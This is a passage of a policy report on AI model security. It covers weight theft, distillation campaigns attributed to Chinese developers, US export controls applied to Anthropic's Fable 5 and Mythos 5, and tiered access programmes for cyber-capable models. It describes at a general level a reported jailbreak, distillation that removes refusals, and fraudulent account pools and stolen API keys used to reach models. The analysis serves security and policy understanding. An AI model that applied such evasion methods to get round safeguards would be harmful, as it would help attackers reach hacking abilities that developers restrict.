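The table adds a hypothetical security team that has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the transfer each day.

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed |
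|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 99% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 91% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 38% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.006% |

The team is equally alert in every row. The slower connection simply gives it more days in which to notice.

Developers can limit outbound traffic because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At about six bytes a word, a 10 Mbit/s connection can carry roughly 200,000 words a second. Images, speech and video are much larger, so a service that offers them needs a higher limit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights can weaken this protection.

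A network limit does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

### Leaks and thefts so far

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that at least one model had leaked permanently while it was among the best in the world, and that a second case arguably counted. The two best-known leaks of language models began with people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta started giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a new family of large language models. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model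 and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Hackers have also stolen weights. In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models were soon circulating online for free.

Other thieves have taken secrets about how companies build their models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and a mistake in March 2026 that exposed the source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Public accounts of these three cases do not mention the loss of a frontier model's weights.

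Some websites claim that sellers on Tor forums already trade stolen weights of frontier models. An advertisement is poor evidence, because many sellers of criminal chatbots lie about their products. Better evidence would be confirmation from the developer, a court case, or a copy that independent researchers had tested.

The criminal chatbot market gives some indirect evidence that there is no large trade in stolen model weights. Even Xanthorox, an expensive service, relied on ordinary commercial models. A seller who could buy a frontier model's weights cheaply would not need to keep replacing banned accounts. But a thief could sell weights privately to a single rich buyer without affecting this market.

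Such a thief would have trouble proving to buyers that the weights were real. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers of information can't judge its value until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. The thief could let a buyer chat with the model, but the buyer couldn't be sure that the questions weren't being forwarded to the real service with a stolen key. The buyer could test the file itself, but would then already have a copy.

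### Whether criminals have reason to steal weights

Stealing weights looks like a bad investment for a criminal who wants to sell access to AI. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which Banerjee describes as a hasty post, argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the scale.

A criminal service would have a similar problem. Suppose a group spends $1 million on the theft, the upper limit for an OC3 operation, and open-weight models catch up after six months. At $60 a month, it would need about 2,800 customers for all six months to recover that, not counting the cost of servers. The criminal chatbot whose code leaked had about 200 paying users. Meanwhile, a mixer can sell the same model using stolen keys, without paying for a break-in. The group could charge more than a mixer if it removed the model's refusals, but it would still have to find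 enough customers willing to pay the higher price.

A public service would also attract the developer's attention. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, or train the model to give a recognisable answer to a secret phrase. Brown and colleagues found that hiding a mark is effective and takes few resources. Developers could then test any service they suspected of using a stolen copy. These methods can identify the model but not the thief, and they can't find a copy that a group runs in private.

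The case against theft is much weaker for a group that wants to use the model for its own purposes. Renting a server that can run a trillion-parameter model costs at most about $1,500 a day, so a group that could afford the theft could also afford the hosting. A terrorist group would also have little reason to care that a better model will come out in a few months. As Nevo says in the interview, a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a more capable one.

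A profit-seeking thief could also try extortion, which requires no customers or servers. Ransomware gangs already steal companies' files and threaten to publish them. An AI company would have strong reasons to pay because publication would destroy much of the model's commercial value and let anyone get a copy and remove its safeguards. But the thief could keep a copy after being paid, and if the company refused, the gang might publish the weights to make its next threat credible. Any terrorist group could then get a frontier model for free.

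A gang might also steal a model's weights to make a single large sale. Banerjee suggests that some states might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts that the weights are worth that much when open models are only a few months behind. If a buyer would pay $100 million, a gang spending $1 million would break even on average with a 1 per cent chance of completing both the theft and the sale.

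States are better able to steal weights than any criminal group, but have reasons not to share them. Banerjee thinks a state would avoid publishing a stolen model because of the diplomatic cost. Passing it secretly to an allied armed group would carry some of the same risk, and the state couldn't control what the group did with it. Even a state that tries to keep its copy secret may lose control of it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers had used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

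### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no break-in, because the copier only needs the model's answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this project and others like it.

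The student in this example already had 72 billion parameters and had learned from an enormous amount of text. The answers from o1 could improve its reasoning, but they could not have produced a capable model from nothing. A copier therefore needs both a good student and access to a good teacher.

A copier can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers to problems. Training then makes the student more likely to produce answers that get high grades, so it can learn from its own attempts instead of only imitating the teacher's.

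Distillation has limits even when the copier has plenty of answers. The student model learns from a sample of what the teacher model can do, and may fail on problems unlike those in the sample. Brown and colleagues note that students usually perform significantly worse than their teachers. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

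### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot also targeted Claude's skill with tools, while DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers.

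The companies reached Claude through relay services like those that sell access to individuals in China. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work, so an individual account might not have looked unusual.

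OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' answers and get round its restrictions. Google reported that attempts to copy Gemini had increased over the previous year. The attack it gave as an example used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, and was much smaller than the one Anthropic described.

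The US government took up the accusations in April and made them more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of copying from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.ai of having collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not accuse the government of directing them.

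The agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. This could spoil the training data and make it harder for the copier to know when to switch accounts. But The Next Web points out that if the suspicion is mistaken, an ordinary customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promises countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The comparison is imperfect because some Chinese developers expressly allow distillation of their models. DeepSeek's licence for R1 does so, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict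 the use of their models' answers to build competitors. But American companies also trained their models on vast amounts of internet text without asking most of its authors, which makes it harder for them to object.

In July the ministry had gone further and denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That denial conflicts with papers by Chinese researchers. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers show that Chinese developers have distilled American models, but they don't show that the developers used fraudulent accounts or worked on the scale that the US agencies allege.

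Distillation is not in itself illegal. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July, and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

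Copied answers could account for a large share of a model's improvement in a particular skill even if they are a small share of its training text, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably change how a trained model behaves. But copying on the scale that Anthropic disclosed could not replace pretraining. If the disclosed exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many.

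The clearest test would be to train two copies of the same student model, one with the American models' answers and one without, and compare them on new problems. A Chinese developer could run that test, but outsiders couldn't repeat it without the company's training data. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the US official's claim is stronger than the public evidence supports. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers catch up in some skills, but they still had to build large models of their own to train on the answers.

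### From a copied model to a criminal's computer

If a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, criminals can download a model with some of the closed model's skills but not necessarily its safeguards. If the company asks only questions that the closed model will answer, it collects no examples of refusals, so the new model doesn't learn to refuse from that data. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial abilities but have weaker limits on their use.

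In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also warned that distillation could remove protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Losing those protections would not necessarily make a model more useful for making a weapon.

The teacher model's refusals limit what a copier can collect. If the teacher refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the student model gets no examples of such explanations. Refusals are less effective at keeping hacking skills from the student, because hacking overlaps with programming and the teacher routinely answers ordinary programming questions.

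Three of the companies in the September advisory have published models that appear in the strongest evidence about misuse. Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole company network. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within months of the alleged copying from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and the model later built working attacks on Firefox. The timing fits the agencies' account, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 learned to hack from American models' answers rather than from Z.ai's own training.

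A criminal group could try distillation itself, using a free open model as the student and stolen keys to reach the teacher. The training can take little computing. If the 10,750 examples from Shanghai averaged 2,000 tokens each, training a 72-billion-parameter model on them once would take about six and a half GPU-hours. Getting answers worth copying is harder, because the teacher's safeguards block the most harmful ones. A group that could get those answers would already have much of what it wanted. Otherwise, it would do better to download a model that a large company had already trained.

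## Export controls on AI models and chips

Governments have long used export laws to keep weapons and civilian goods with military uses away from foreign rivals. In June 2026 the US government applied these laws to two of Anthropic's AI models, and the public lost access to one of them for nearly three weeks.

### How the law works

The main American statute on export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the president regulate exports of goods, software and technology, mostly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a company to get a licence before exporting one.

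Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Export controls also cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing such information can count as an export.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer with Brazilian citizenship and a US work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The rule would not apply if the engineer were a permanent US resident. Information that anyone can freely obtain is mostly exempt from these rules.

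The US Commerce Department normally creates a new control by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes Commerce's regular use of such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A broader public rule often follows.

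### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export the most advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

The Commerce Department exempted all published weights, and also closed models weaker than the best published one. Requiring licences for those closed models would have achieved little, since foreigners could already download something better. But *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, points out that the exemption for published weights left most open-weight development uncontrolled. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also high. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only about a seventeenth of that.

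On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. A year later, GAO found that Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding it and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though many accounts describe it as repealed.

Commerce sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to formally rescind the existing rule by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Until that happens, the rule is still law, though the government has promised not to enforce it. Another law firm, Pillsbury, warns that exporters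 still face some legal risk because the government has five years to bring a case.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a smaller group. On 12 June 2026, the company received an is-informed letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in the United States or abroad.

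Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. Many use its models through another company's software and never log in to Anthropic. A bank might have thousands of employees from dozens of countries using one API key, and Anthropic would see only the bank. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warns that the order could cover this indirect use. Within hours of the order, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

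Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only spoken evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before Fable's release, testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

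David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that this partner was apparently Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused.

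Both accounts could be partly true. Defenders routinely ask models to repair programs, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same information. How much the jailbreak mattered depends on whether it would also have worked on serious, unknown flaws, which Anthropic's examples don't show.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. For a few days Fable remained unavailable to everyone, even though it had tighter safeguards than Mythos. The government knew who would be using Mythos, which helps explain the difference.

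Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable began to return the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. At first, the filters also diverted some routine programming requests to Opus 4.8. The company promised to let the government test future models and safeguards before release and to share information about jailbreaks. It was not clear which of these steps persuaded Commerce to lift the controls.

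### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

In the June letter, Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that provision to require a licence for every foreign person, whether a Canadian hospital or a Chinese spy agency.

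A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when its model answers a question, because the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

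Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops this objection by comparing a model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code. The exclusion applies even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code.

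That weakens one argument the government could make, that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. If object code isn't a deemed export just because someone could slowly reconstruct the source code from it, a model's answers may not be one just because someone could use them for distillation. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, since sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export. But a user abroad doesn't receive Fable's code or weights.

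Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that explains how to attack a computer network might qualify if it contains information needed to use controlled hacking tools. The government would then not need to show that the user had received the model, because the user certainly receives the answer.

On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Commerce's letter, the law professor Rozenshtein wrote that the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The letter fits his theory poorly because it restricted whole models rather than particular answers and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify any controlled items that the models were needed to develop or use.

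The Diffusion Rule would not have solved the problem even if Commerce had enforced it, because it controlled the export of model weights and Anthropic was not sending Fable's weights to customers.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits, sued the government and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

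Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving the court little to cancel. American courts often dismiss such cases, but can proceed if the government could easily repeat its action. No ruling seems to have been reported, so the case has not resolved whether access to a model is an export.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

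The best argument for a private letter is that it is faster than a rule, which can take officials months to write. If a jailbreak had really made Fable usable as a weapon, criminals could have exploited it in that time. But once the emergency was over, Commerce could have published its criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to export. Mayer Brown suggests adding a temporary category to the control list, which would set public criteria for every developer.

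### From voluntary review towards licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have authorised it, because the president cited no statute that allows such a system and Congress had not passed one.

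OpenAI went through a similar process before any framework was finished. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

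Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and says it is still unclear which models the framework covers.

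Conner argues that a request is not voluntary if refusing it can lead to punishment. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so a polite request to delay GPT-5.6 carried an obvious threat. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports this part of its case. Asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

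The arrangement still differs from ordinary licensing. A developer that refuses a review breaks no law, and the threat behind the request depends on a power that a court might reject. But to challenge that power, a company would have to be willing to lose its best product while it waited for a ruling. The arrangement also lacks the published standards and the way to appeal that a normal licensing system would give developers. Conner worries that without them an administration could favour its friends. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to create a power to do so.

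Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Early government review could help a little to keep models from criminals. Testers might find a jailbreak before criminals do, and releasing a model to only a few partners leaves fewer accounts to steal. But GPT-5.6's limited release lasted only 12 days.

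### How the law applies to each route

Export law requires exporters to ask permission, so it works only when the exporter obeys the law and knows who the recipient is. The routes that criminals use usually don't meet both conditions.

| Route | Who would need a licence if the law covered the model | Why the group may still get access |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbot running on a commercial model | The AI company | It sees the seller's account, not the seller's customers |
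| Stolen account or key | The AI company | The thief looks like an approved customer |
| Open-weight download | Usually nobody, because published models are exempt | Anyone can download the file |
| Stolen weights | The thief, when sending them abroad | The thief won't apply |
| Distillation | The AI company | The copier uses accounts in other people's names |

The June order stopped people from using Fable through stolen keys because Anthropic turned the model off for everyone. If the company had been able to screen users by nationality, a foreign thief with an American customer's key could have kept using it. The shutdown also cut off legitimate users, and Axios reports that the sudden loss of access weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

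Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order let an American fraudster use Fable but barred a French security researcher. A jailbreak works equally well whatever the user's nationality. Commerce's legal powers concern foreign threats, so it had to describe a flaw in the safeguards as a problem of foreign access.

When someone steals model weights, export law mainly gives prosecutors another charge, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It could also make theft harder by forcing developers to restrict which employees can handle controlled weights. But developers would have to restrict employees by citizenship, which has little to do with whether someone would take a bribe. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

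Published models are the largest gap in export controls. The US government faced a similar problem in 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP. Export law then treated strong encryption as a weapon, but copies quickly spread abroad. Investigators spent about three years on the case and dropped it in 1996 without charging him, and even a conviction would not have removed the copies people already had.

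The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exemption before the next American developer publishes a powerful model. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Even a successful rule would not bind Chinese developers.

Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in other ways, partly in response to the distillation campaigns. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from hosting GLM-5.3, but they would do much less to stop a criminal who already has a copy or can download one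 from a site abroad.

### Chips and the remote-access gap

Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with a review of each application.

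Smugglers get around the restrictions by sending chips through other countries or lying about the buyer. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

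A criminal group can run a trillion-parameter model on a single server with eight chips. The middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in one year would fill 17,500 of these servers. Most groups would not need to smuggle chips, because they can rent a server or break into someone else's.

Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and train models on them without any chip entering China. In its advisory opinions, BIS took the view that renting out computing power is generally not an export to the customer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS warned in a May 2025 policy that existing controls can still apply to chips used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not affect most commercial rental.

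The Remote Access Security Act would close much of this gap by letting BIS regulate foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. The bill casts doubt on the government's position on Fable, because Congress would not need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

The Act would do less to stop distillation, because the companies Anthropic accused of it used fraudulent accounts. A licence requirement could increase the penalties, but Anthropic would still have to find out who was behind each account.

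### What controls can delay

The best argument for export controls is that they slow down states and large developers, whose models may later reach everyone else. A Chinese company that gets fewer chips may take longer to train a powerful model. If it publishes the weights, criminals get the model later too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

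By a rough calculation, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,700 chips running for 100 days, if each chip sustains 400 trillion calculations a second. The middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is more than 80 times that. A model trained with a hundred times as much computing would need about 168,000 chips for the same period, which is more than the middle estimate. Developers could need fewer smuggled chips than this, because newer chips are faster and Chinese developers also have chips that they bought legally or that Chinese companies made. Still, controls are much more likely to slow the largest training runs than to prevent a model like Kimi K2.5.

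Nobody knows how much delay the controls have caused. In 2026, after more than three years of chip controls, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were roughly four to eight months behind the frontier. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter, but Chinese developers might also have had less reason to make their training efficient. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

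Any delay also depends on enforcement. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports. But as of July 2026, it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

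## How developers decide who may use a powerful model

Export law leaves most customer checks to the companies that run the models. For a closed model, the company first checks the user's location and payment. Some users must also prove their identity or qualify for a higher level of access. Automated filters then screen users' requests, and the company can ban accounts.

### Location, payment and identity

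In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported regions, such as mainland China, to any company more than half owned by firms based there, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains that Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. The rule stops such a company from openly signing a contract. It is much less effective against customers of a relay, whose requests reach Anthropic from a permitted country, and it does nothing to stop criminals who live in a permitted country.

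Sign-up checks on email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards add a cost to each account, which matters most to people who need thousands of them. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a distillation campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba. One pool in that campaign held nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. If each had cost $20 to set up, the pool would have cost about $100,000. Alibaba could afford that, but the operator of a criminal chatbot with 200 customers could not. The checks do less to stop a person planning one attack, who may need only one account.

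Anthropic also asks some users for identification, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification* reported in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic rejects photocopies and screenshots, so stolen scans are of little use to a criminal.

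The check confirms who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A person with a clean record can pass the check on another person's behalf, and a reseller can pass it and then sell access to strangers. A thief who breaks into a verified customer's account doesn't have to pass it. In one case in the threat report, hackers whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used an API key stolen from a company to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

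### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Strict checks on everyone would drive away ordinary customers, so developers reserve them for people who want the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing, announcing on 7 April 2026 that it would not release the model to the public. The members were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

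Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The project's partners were to use Mythos Preview to find and fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

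In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

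A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with the filters that pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. Filters that cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers block some of both, so security professionals needed another way to use the blocked abilities.

Since 6 October they have been able to apply to an expanded programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

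| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
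| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers | The highest-risk attack testing | Up to 25 | None |

Members of Project Glasswing are moving to the top tier. All three tiers include Mythos models but with different safeguards, so access to Mythos no longer shows how much a user is allowed to do with it. In April Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to anyone outside about 50 organisations. By late 2026 an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use its more capable successors for defensive work.

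The higher tiers require more evidence. A company's own testing team must show its skill through certificates, published work or an internal report, and must document the company's security programme. Someone with authority over the target system must approve each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic forbids certain uses, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

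Anthropic also requires approved customers to protect their accounts. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins, and customers' software will have to use short-lived credentials instead of API keys. Until then, keys in that tier expire within seven days. A seven-day limit would have ended the ShinyHunters case about two weeks sooner, though a thief can still do a lot of damage in a week.

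### OpenAI, Google and the biology programmes

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with one task, writing a program that demonstrates a published flaw in a widely used web toolkit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for approved defenders wrote the program but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, agreed to do both.

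OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. As with Fable and Mythos, approved customers mostly get fewer restrictions. By November 2026 OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes in its model comparison.

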